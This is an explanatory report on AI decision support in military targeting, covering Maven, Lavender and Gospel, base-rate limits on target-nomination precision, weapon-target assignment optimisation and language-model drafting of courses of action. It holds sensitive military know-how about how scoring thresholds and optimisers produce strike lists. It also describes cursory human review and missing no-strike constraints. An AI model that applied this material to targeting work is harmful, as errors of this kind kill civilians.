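# AI decision support in military targeting and strike planning: error, verification and human deliberation

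## How a strike is planned and where AI enters

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force decides what to attack, with which weapons and when. Intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and planners do most of the work, and a commander makes the decision and is accountable for it. Over the past decade, several armed forces have begun using artificial intelligence in this process. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, names Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the US Maven Smart System, and mentions Chinese experiments.

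These are decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Some produce target nominations, which are proposals that the force consider attacking a particular person, object or place. Others help a staff write courses of action, which are candidate plans that state what a force would do, with which units, in what order and when. The value of either kind of proposal depends on the steps before and after it, most of which are older than the software.

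### The planning of one strike

Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* has described US strike planning in six steps, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reproduces (CENTCOM is US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East). A commander with an objective asks for options. An intelligence directorate draws on satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the various strikes. One directorate turns the database into a war plan, and another turns the plan into air tasking orders, the documents that assign missions to flying units.

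Joshi's list does not include the estimate of civilian harm as a separate item. That estimate depends on the choice of weapon, since a larger bomb reaches people whom a smaller one would spare. The lawyer needs it because the law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Joshi's list also ends before the strike itself and the assessment afterwards, when analysts judge what the weapons did and whether the target needs another attack. The no-strike list protects a school only if someone has recorded that the building is a school. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 drew wide attention to this weakness.

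Target development is the slow part of planning a strike. War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State* is a first-hand account by the targeting officer of a small Marine task force in Iraq in 2016. The Islamic State kept weapons in a former army depot that covered more than 45 square kilometres and had over a hundred fortified bunkers. The officer had to find out which bunkers it used. A drone circled over one small part of the site at a time while an analyst beside the pilot noted any activity. The officer then watched the footage again, though at least two people had already seen it, and pasted stills into PowerPoint. This took several months. On 31 October, aircraft from seven countries carried out the strike, one of 60 he worked on in a ten-month deployment.

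His second example, a house and shed on the bank of the Euphrates, is more informative about checking. Extensive reporting indicated that the site was a staging post for weapons, and the task force had seen groups of up to twelve men there, some of them armed. The officer nominated the target, and higher headquarters approved it on condition that someone watch the place immediately before the strike, because civilians used the road in front. As two aircraft were about to begin their final approach, four men walked up from the river and went into the house. A liaison officer telephoned to ask whether they carried weapons and whether the target was still valid. The targeting officer could not tell whether the men were armed, but he judged from the earlier intelligence that they belonged to the Islamic State, and the strike went ahead.

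Headquarters had approved a building as a target based on a file. The telephone call was about four people who were not in the file, and the officer had only a few seconds of poor video to go on. When the dust cleared, the feed showed that both buildings had been destroyed, but it did not show who the men were, and the officer writes that he is still not sure.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

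Both of those strikes were deliberate targeting, in which a force plans in advance from a vetted list. Deliberate air strikes follow a fixed timetable. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the US joint air tasking cycle has a lead time of 72 hours and covers target development and nomination, weaponeering, assigning aircraft and producing the order. In dynamic targeting, the force strikes something it finds during operations, too late to include on the list, such as a missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel.

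Deliberate and dynamic strikes raise the same questions, but different people answer them, with different amounts of time. For a deliberate strike, analysts and a targeting officer spend days or months establishing what the place is, the weaponeer and the lawyer work from a written file, a headquarters approves the strike, and someone checks again before weapons are released. For a dynamic strike, the people on watch in an operations centre have to do all of this together, and may have only minutes. An analyst identifies the target from live sensors, a weapons specialist checks which weapons are within reach, a lawyer advises if one is available, and the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides. They also lack the long record of what normally happens at the site, which the officer in Iraq relied on when the four men appeared.

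Michael Kurilla, a retired general and former head of Central Command, described a system that could "dynamically prosecute" more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A thousand targets a day averages about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so individual reviewers can take longer, but together they must still give all those targets the attention they need. Whatever technology they use, commanders must by law keep civilian casualties as low as feasible, and military lawyers advise them. Lyngaas reports that the law doesn't explicitly limit where AI may enter the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

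### The kinds of software

"AI" in this setting covers several quite different programs, and they enter at different steps.

AI first enters strike planning in target development, through image recognition. An image recognition program learns from labelled pictures to mark objects (vehicles, launchers, people) in satellite images or drone video. Anomaly detection, a related technique, compares pictures of the same place over time and flags changes. Either would have spared the officer in Iraq much of his viewing, which is why he argues for them. He thinks his team could have finished the bunker file in weeks, but this is one experienced officer's untested estimate.

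Scoring systems rank potential targets. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, explains them through an invented strike. Software scores each resident of a town from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, based on their posts, contacts and movements. Seven or above counts as membership, and the man in the story scores exactly seven. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms. Airwars presents the technology as real and the story as fiction, so the story isn't evidence of how often such things happen. It does show that someone has to choose the cut-off, and that the man would not have been a target if the cut-off had been eight.

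Staff use optimisers in the later steps, when they assign forces. An optimiser takes a list of targets with priorities, a list of aircraft and weapons with their ranges and loads, and an estimate of the chance that each weapon destroys each target. It then searches for the assignment that achieves the most within those limits. It does not check the target list, so if a school is listed by mistake, an optimiser that works correctly will still plan an efficient strike on it.

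Large language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text in response to instructions, can be used at almost any stage of planning that involves reading or writing. Staffs use them to search reports, translate intercepted messages, summarise and draft. Software can also draft whole courses of action, which the US Air Force has tried in its DASH experiments. A language model's characteristic error is a fluent but unsupported statement, which is harder to notice than a box that image-recognition software has drawn around the wrong truck.

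These programs use one another's output. A mistaken detection may raise a score, the score may put a name on a list, and a language model may then write up the list without mentioning that the original detection was uncertain.

### Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System brings most of these programs onto one platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The contract was worth up to $480 million in 2024, and its ceiling rose to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to Reuters reporting in The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg announced that Maven would become a program of record by the end of September, which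 would give it stable long-term funding.

Defense One sums up Maven in three functions: it generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage afterwards. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how a user can select a potential target and move it into a workflow for military leaders to consider. He said this had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections by hand from one to the next. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define decision-support systems more broadly, by six functions: they take in data of all kinds, generate information for each user, let users build their own displays and reports, automate steps that carry out a decision, share one body of knowledge, and connect directly to existing systems. The automated steps can include writing the order to the firing unit and sending it once a person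 has approved the target.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report 20,000 active users by 2025 and licences at every US combatant command by early 2026. They also repeat the best-known figure about the system, that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq invasion of 2003. This figure does not show how many of the targets were correct in either year.

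Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. Defense One, inferring from outside the programme, treats it as an add-on, a sophisticated interface through which an operator works with the other tools. Its reasons are that Maven's data-fusion and damage-assessment parts predate language models, that Palantir's platform offered other models before Claude reached classified networks, and that Claude, on Joshi's account, helps to synchronise the other modules and does not recommend targets directly. *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report published by CNA, cites two sources who said that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, and one who said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to replace it. The BBC's sources, summarised in Polish in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI.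 "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, went further, saying that data from Maven passed to Claude and other language models, which helped to identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. CNN's sources also said that Claude helped to flag targets.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. If another module makes ten thousand detections and a language model helps decide which of them reach a one-page report, the model has not formally recommended a target, but it has affected what the commander considers. The term "interface" is probably accurate, but it probably understates the role the model played.

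The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude, but accounts differ on when. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and in February 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its products. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that an official had confirmed that all use had ceased, but that several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after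 blacklisting company, BBC told*).

There is less disagreement about what replaced Anthropic's AI. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports an 11 October television interview in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, together with open-weight models (which anybody may download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael had already mentioned Maven users working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. According to Sankar, the people who build applications on the platform choose the model. Both men have an interest in the change looking painless, and neither offered measurements. An error rate for Maven with one language model is a poor guide to its error rate with another, and the model may now differ from one application to the next.

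### Decision support, autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

With a decision-support system such as Maven, a person selects the target, and other people or weapons then engage it. An autonomous weapon, under the Pentagon's 2012 definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has switched it on. Public argument often conflates Maven with these "killer robots", but they differ in who selects the target, even when a person selects in haste from a list that software drew up.

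The definition comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, on both crewed and uncrewed platforms, and bans no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the text leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Some weapons cannot proceed until senior officials have reviewed them. According to a separate Breaking Defense article (2023), the deputy secretary can waive most of that review if there is an urgent military need, and a spokesperson said that up to 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it.

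A planning platform in a headquarters fits this scheme poorly. The directive covers weapons, and rules for weapons do not specify how accurate a target nomination must be or how long a reviewer should have to examine it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software kill chain is itself a weapon system and that the Pentagon should change its definition to include it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, proposes updating the existing definitions while keeping their structure. Officials also cite the directive when asked about AI in war generally, as one did to Lyngaas in May 2026, which makes it seem to cover more than it does.

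The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A revision may already exist, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 version is the latest that can be described with any confidence.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not released. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The revision calls current practice "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. Such systems would remove much of the distinction between decision support and autonomy. The revision also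 warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and adds material on reducing civilian harm. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Soundness, cost and judgment

Human review helps only if the reviewer can tell a good proposal from a bad one in the time available. Three quantities affect whether the reviewer can do this, and a hypothetical example shows them together.

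Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and labels 900 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of nominations it labels correctly, is 90 per cent, and 100 nominations are wrong. Finding those 100 requires verification, which means checking each nomination against evidence, constraints and law before approval. At ten minutes each, 1,000 checks take about 167 hours of work. The equivalent measure for a plan is viability, which is whether evaluators judge that a force could carry it out and that it would serve the commander's intent. A plan can also fail because it leaves out a relevant consideration.

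The results also depend on how well the reviewers judge nominations. If they reject 60 of the 100 bad ones, 40 go through. Some of those errors may come from automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. If the reviewers also reject 45 of the 900 good nominations, some of those rejections may come from algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Discussion among staff could improve or worsen both figures.

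Official claims about speed seldom include all three. Sankar said in his October interview that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If that person also did all the checking in those four hours, each strike would get an average of 14.4 seconds. Presumably other people also check the strikes, in which case the comparison should include their hours.

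## How AI nominates targets and why it misidentifies some

Ninety per cent precision is hard to reach when software searches a large population for a small number of combatants. Most of the difficulty is arithmetic and would remain even with well-built software and good data. War adds further errors because records go out of date and people under bombardment change their habits.

### From sensor data to a list

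Maven now receives more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). To train image recognition for such feeds, people first label pictures, for example by marking a warship and recording what it is. The training set contains at least 4 million labelled images, according to the Wikipedia entry *Project Maven*. Engineers then adjust a model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible.

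Next, they run the trained model on new data. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, told The Cipher Brief that this step, called inference, produces detections. A detection normally comes with a score for how strongly the new object resembles the labelled ones. Software that assesses people works in much the same way, but it uses data on calls, contacts and movements instead of images. Israel's Lavender gives every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to a militant group or be close to one, according to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026).

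A score nominates nobody until someone sets a threshold, such as the seven out of ten in the story by Airwars.

### Precision and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of combatants the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-combatants it flags. Engineers can estimate both by running the software on people whose status they know. Precision, the share of flagged people who are combatants, depends on these two rates and on the base rate, which is the share of combatants in the population being searched.

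Bayes' rule connects these quantities. Write C for "is a combatant" and F for "the system flags this person". Then

P(C given F) = P(F given C) × P(C) / P(F)

The left side is precision. On the right, P(F given C) is the sensitivity and P(C) is the base rate. Every flagged person is either a combatant or someone else, so P(F) is the sum of two parts: sensitivity × base rate, and false positive rate × (1 − base rate). Substituting gives

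precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose software screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are combatants. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent, so it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 combatants. Its false positive rate is only 1 per cent, but that rate applies to the other 990,000 people, so it also flags 9,900 non-combatants. Of the 18,900 people on the resulting list, 9,000 are combatants, a precision of about 48 per cent.

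This system classifies 98.9 per cent of the million people correctly, while a program that flagged nobody would score 99 per cent. A vendor could truthfully quote the first figure as the system's accuracy, but accuracy in this sense is close to useless for judging a target list.

To reach 90 per cent precision with the same 9,000 correct flags, the list could hold only 1,000 wrong ones. That is 1,000 out of 990,000, a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, or a tenth of the system's current rate. Better sensitivity would hardly help. Even if the system caught every combatant, its precision would be only 50 per cent with the false positive rate still at 1 per cent. Searching a population with a higher share of combatants would help much more. If one person in five were a combatant, the original system would have a precision of about 96 per cent. A trial on a sample rich in combatants therefore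 overstates how precise the system will be when a force screens a whole city.

### Lowering the threshold

Commanders who want more targets can get them without new intelligence by lowering the threshold. The figures below extend the example with invented error rates. The high threshold has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent. The low threshold has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 3 per cent.

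| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 495 | 92% |
| Middle | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Low | 9,500 | 29,700 | 24% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low more than doubles the list, from 18,900 names to 39,200. Of the 20,300 new names, 500 belong to combatants, or about one in 40. Most combatants were already on the list, and the rest had scores similar to those of a very large number of civilians. The whole list's precision of 24 per cent is already low, and it greatly overstates the precision among the names the commander has just added.

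But the high threshold misses 4,000 combatants, and an officer whose soldiers have to face them will reasonably count that as a failure of the system. No setting avoids both kinds of error, so somebody has to decide how many wrong names are acceptable for each right one. A daily quota fixes this ratio implicitly, because analysts who must deliver a set number of names will go as far down the scores as the quota requires.

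### Where the errors come from

The example treats the error rates as fixed, but in practice they depend on what the software measures, who labelled its training data, and how much the world has changed since then.

Software cannot observe membership of an armed group, so it relies on proxies. Dwoskin's *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by NZ Herald, lists several that could raise a person's Lavender score: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address and phone number, or appearing in Hamas files. Human Rights Watch raised similar concerns in September 2024 after examining military publications, though it cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible. As *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out, people in a devastated territory also change phones and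 move repeatedly to survive. If those habits raise the score, displacement will increase the false positive rate just when the army is using the system most. In the example above, a rise in that rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent would cut precision from 90 to 48 per cent, even with no change to the software.

Proxies also distort the estimate of how many other people are in the building. A soldier told Dwoskin that his unit used a program to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast, divided that count by the number of residents, and showed green if the result was 25 per cent or less. This method can undercount people because small children do not carry phones and batteries run out. If half the residents were at home and only half of those had a working phone, the program would have put occupancy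 at 25 per cent and shown green.

Language also causes errors. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit, according to the investigation in the NZ Herald. An internal audit found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer.

Labelling the images has also been a problem. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on the project, told The Wire China that they labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images when they got fed up. Commercial firms did the work with varying success, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

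Labelling people is harder than labelling equipment, since two competent analysts will usually agree on what a tank is but may disagree on who is a militant. Woodcock and Rehak describe Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning. The training data contain known members of armed groups and many people whose status is unknown, and the model identifies people in the second group who resemble those in the first. If the known members include clerks in a Hamas-run ministry, the model will learn to flag people who live like clerks. The method also makes the false positive rate difficult to measure, because that requires a set of confirmed civilians.

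A model can also fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, which engineers call data drift. Maven's early models learned largely from drone footage of the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise tanks or tell when a tank had lost its turret, and they failed in snow. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans gathered new satellite images and had the software companies retrain the models, partly on the column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Scores recovered, but only after the war's opening weeks, when a force probably has the most to gain from finding targets quickly.

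Finally, a correct record may become wrong if it is not updated, as happened with the school at Minab. Before the Gaza war, Israeli analysts had to update their target files continuously. During the war, soldiers used facial recognition to match people in their homes with photographs of Hamas members. One soldier told Dwoskin that the matches seemed accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody had checked whether those people were still active in the organisation. Their nomination as targets depended on their current activity, which a face match cannot establish.

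Senior commanders could have caught some of these mistakes if they had known which findings to doubt. According to the former senior officials in NZ Herald, the intelligence reports that reached commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source.

### Maven's published detection figures

The public accuracy figures for Maven's image recognition come mostly from journalists and do not all measure the same thing. The earliest dates from December 2017, when the software first analysed video from ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections in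 Somalia were wrong more than half the time.

The gap may be due to differences in place and conditions, or in what "accuracy" meant. Suppose 100 vehicles pass under a drone and the software marks 80 of them, along with 90 rocks, shadows and huts. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 53 per cent of its marks are wrong. Operators in Somalia had roughly this experience. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that the software picked up everything and that its marks flickered because it assessed each still of the video separately. At 30 stills a second, a detector that recognises an object in 80 per cent of them misses it in six stills every second.

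The operators disconnected the detection software but returned to it after a Maven contractor worked beside them. During a live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. A detector with poor precision can still be useful if someone has time to discard the false alarms. However, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

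The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a Bloomberg report of late February 2024, the opening of which appeared that month in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relays that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time. These figures appear to measure sensitivity, though it is hard to be sure without the test's design, and they don't show how often the software or the analysts marked something that was not there. The comparison also doesn't account for the much larger area that the software can search. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers had raised this objection themselves, and that for years they had lacked any human baseline.

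No newer overall figure appears to be public. Officials have since spoken mostly about speed and procedure. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent, partly because models had become more accurate and efficient (Defense One, 2025). NGA has also introduced a standard model card, which records how a model performs, and has accredited two image-analysis models, according to MeriTalk. On its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency claims "high accuracy". Manson gives a less favourable account of the effort to recognise Chinese warships, which began in 2023. Officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the models can identify a Chinese destroyer, but a splash of seawater on a drone boat's single lens can make the software lose track of a ship.

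The 60 per cent figure is more than two and a half years old, too old to quote as Maven's current performance. Image recognition has probably improved since then, at least through retraining. But adding language models also raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media. If precision stayed at a hypothetical 90 per cent, wrong nominations would rise from 100 a day to 500. The error rate would have to fall by four-fifths to keep them at 100.

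### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Of Israel's two best-known systems, Lavender nominates people and Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) nominates buildings and other structures, according to +972 Magazine, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet that exposed both. Gospel uses hundreds of predictive algorithms and a shared store of intelligence to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

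Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, said that in the fighting of May 2021 the machine produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had once produced 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that these figures count nominations, so they do not show a matching increase in strikes. There seems to be no public error rate for Gospel.

Abraham's *Lavender*, published in April 2024 by +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army gave officers blanket permission to adopt its lists. They also said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were errors. That figure comes from an internal check described by anonymous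 sources, and no outside body has audited it.

Read literally, one wrong identification in ten is a claim about precision, and it implies some 3,700 wrong names among the 37,000. When newspapers call it an "error rate", readers may confuse it with the false positive rate, which would have to be far lower. If Lavender scored all of Gaza's roughly two million people, 3,700 wrong names would mean a false positive rate below 0.2 per cent. That would be remarkably good for software that infers membership from phone habits and contacts. The figure may be correct, particularly if the threshold was high when the army did its check, but the army may also have been generous about what counted as a correct identification. The article, in the extract published by Longreads (2024), says that the system makes what the army regarded as "errors" and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection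 to militants. If the army accepted loose connections as correct, it would have reported better precision than it would have found under the law of armed conflict. If commanders lowered the threshold after the check, the 10 per cent figure no longer describes the list they used.

Strike records might not show how many people the algorithms misidentify. A later +972 investigation alleges that when the army kills someone an algorithm nominated, it always records that person as a terrorist. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* relays the allegation, which should be treated with caution because TRT Haber is a Turkish state broadcaster and its headline calls the Israeli army genocidal. If the allegation is true, the army's records would show no false positives among the dead, whatever the real number.

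The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer Abraham interviewed, who said that he normally spent about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was a man. He was describing his own practice in the early weeks, but many later articles repeat the figure as though it were the army's average.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a public explanation in June 2024, it described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that a person's inclusion did not establish that the army could lawfully attack them. It said analysts had to investigate Gospel's suggestions independently and obtain an authorised officer's approval. It later told the *Post* that such tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Nover noted in *Israel's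 lethal AI* that the military had not denied that Lavender exists. The military described its procedures but gave no error rates or review times, and a rule requiring independent checks does not show that officers carried them out.

Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation drew on more than a dozen interviews and some documents. According to the version in NZ Herald, vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the investigation in a footnote to conclude that early reporting of reviews lasting seconds "was likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

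The footnote overstates its source. Dwoskin's sources also said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which is the same check Abraham's officer described. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. The two investigations suggest that review times varied enormously. Some reviews very likely took only 20 seconds, but there is good reason to doubt that this was typical. Both investigations depend on anonymous witnesses, partly because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission.

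Kahn and colleagues' argument about the standards that commanders set is better supported. Two people told Dwoskin that, at the start of the war, the army cut the number of human-derived pieces of intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. In the earlier example of a million people, suppose each independent check passes 90 per cent of the combatants on the list and 10 per cent of the others. About one name in 75 is then wrong after two checks, compared with one in nine after a single check. These are not Lavender's figures, and the second check would help less if both pieces of intelligence had the same flaw. Two of Abraham's sources also said that, early in the war, the army was willing to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one low-ranking militant, so one wrong name could lead to many deaths.

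## How AI composes strike plans and where the plans fail

After a headquarters approves a list of targets, its staff must decide which forces attack which targets, with what weapons, in what order and when. Optimisers and large language models can both propose a plan, but they fail in different ways, so a reviewer has to check each kind of plan for different errors.

### Weapon-target assignment

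Operations researchers call the optimiser's task weapon-target assignment. In the founding work, the aim was to minimise the expected value of surviving enemy targets, according to *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026). Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the usual version, which maximises the expected value destroyed and has the same solution.

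Write v_i for the value of target i, p_ij for the chance that one weapon of type j destroys target i, x_ij for the number of weapons of type j sent against target i, and D_j for the stock of type j. The optimiser chooses whole numbers x_ij to

maximise Σ_i v_i × [1 − Π_j (1 − p_ij)^x_ij]

subject to Σ_i x_ij ≤ D_j for every weapon type j

In the first line, 1 − p_ij is the chance that one weapon fails, and raising it to the power x_ij gives the chance that all the weapons of that type fail. Multiplying across weapon types gives the chance that the target survives everything sent against it, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that it is destroyed. The formula multiplies this by the target's value and adds up the results for all targets. The second line stops the optimiser from using more weapons than the force has.

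Suppose there are two targets, A worth 10 and B worth 4, and three identical weapons, each with a 50 per cent chance of destroying whichever target it attacks.

| Weapons on A | Weapons on B | Expected value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 3 | 3.5 |

The optimiser sends two weapons to A and one to B. The first weapon on B adds 2, while a third on A would add only 1.25 because it matters only if the first two fail.

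Four options are easy to compare by hand, but the number of options grows very quickly as weapons and targets are added. The problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Practical tools therefore simplify it. In missile defence, for example, the ideal program would choose the assignments and the interceptors' flight paths together. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) explains that this is too slow at realistic scale, so working systems choose the assignments separately, using a rough score for each pair of interceptor and target.

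### The constraint nobody encoded

The objective contains only values, probabilities and stocks. Suppose the rules for the night forbid attacking B because the hospital next door is full. If a planner adds the constraint that no weapon may go to B, the best plan puts all three weapons on A and scores 8.75. If nobody adds it, the optimiser returns the same plan as before, with one weapon on B and a score of 9.5.

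The forbidden plan has the higher score because a constraint changes the answer only when it rules out the plan that would otherwise have won. So when a constraint that matters is missing, an optimiser that works perfectly will choose a plan that breaks it, and better search will only find that plan more reliably.

The same applies to military requirements. Norkin points out that expected value may be a poor guide when a force must destroy some targets with near certainty, and he adds a constraint that caps each such target's chance of survival. If B in the example needed at least a 70 per cent chance of destruction, it would take two weapons and the plan's score would fall to 8, so maximising the total alone would not produce that plan.

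Shin, Lee and Choi (2019), in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, show how leaving out a constraint can make a missile defence plan look stronger than it is. Interceptors that fly too close together can collide, or one can lock on to another instead of the incoming missile, and most earlier formulations ignored this. In a simulation with two launchers and six incoming missiles, the optimiser assigned ten interceptors when the program left interference out and eight when it was included. Adding the constraint raised the solving time from 0.1 seconds to three hours, which gives a staff in a hurry a reason to leave such constraints out. However, the program found its eventual answer in under 100 seconds and spent the rest of the time confirming that nothing better existed.

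By multiplying the chances of failure, the formula also assumes that each weapon's success is independent of the others'. Two weapons that each have a 50 per cent chance of destroying A would then have a 75 per cent chance together. But if the figure is 50 per cent because A may not be at the recorded coordinates, both weapons will hit or miss together, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

### COA-GPT and drafting from documents

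An exact optimiser produces plans that satisfy every encoded constraint. A language model's plans may violate some, but the model can work directly from a staff's existing documents, without anyone first turning them into numbers.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early attempt at the US Army Research Laboratory to write military plans with a language model. The system used GPT-4 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model. Its standing instructions described the job of a commander's assistant and included short extracts from doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence. The user supplied the objective, the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units and their positions. Within seconds the model wrote a course of action with a name, an overview and one command for every friendly unit. The overview had to explain why the plan was feasible in the time, space and resources available,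 acceptable in cost and risk, suitable for the mission, and distinguishable from the other plans. The user could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

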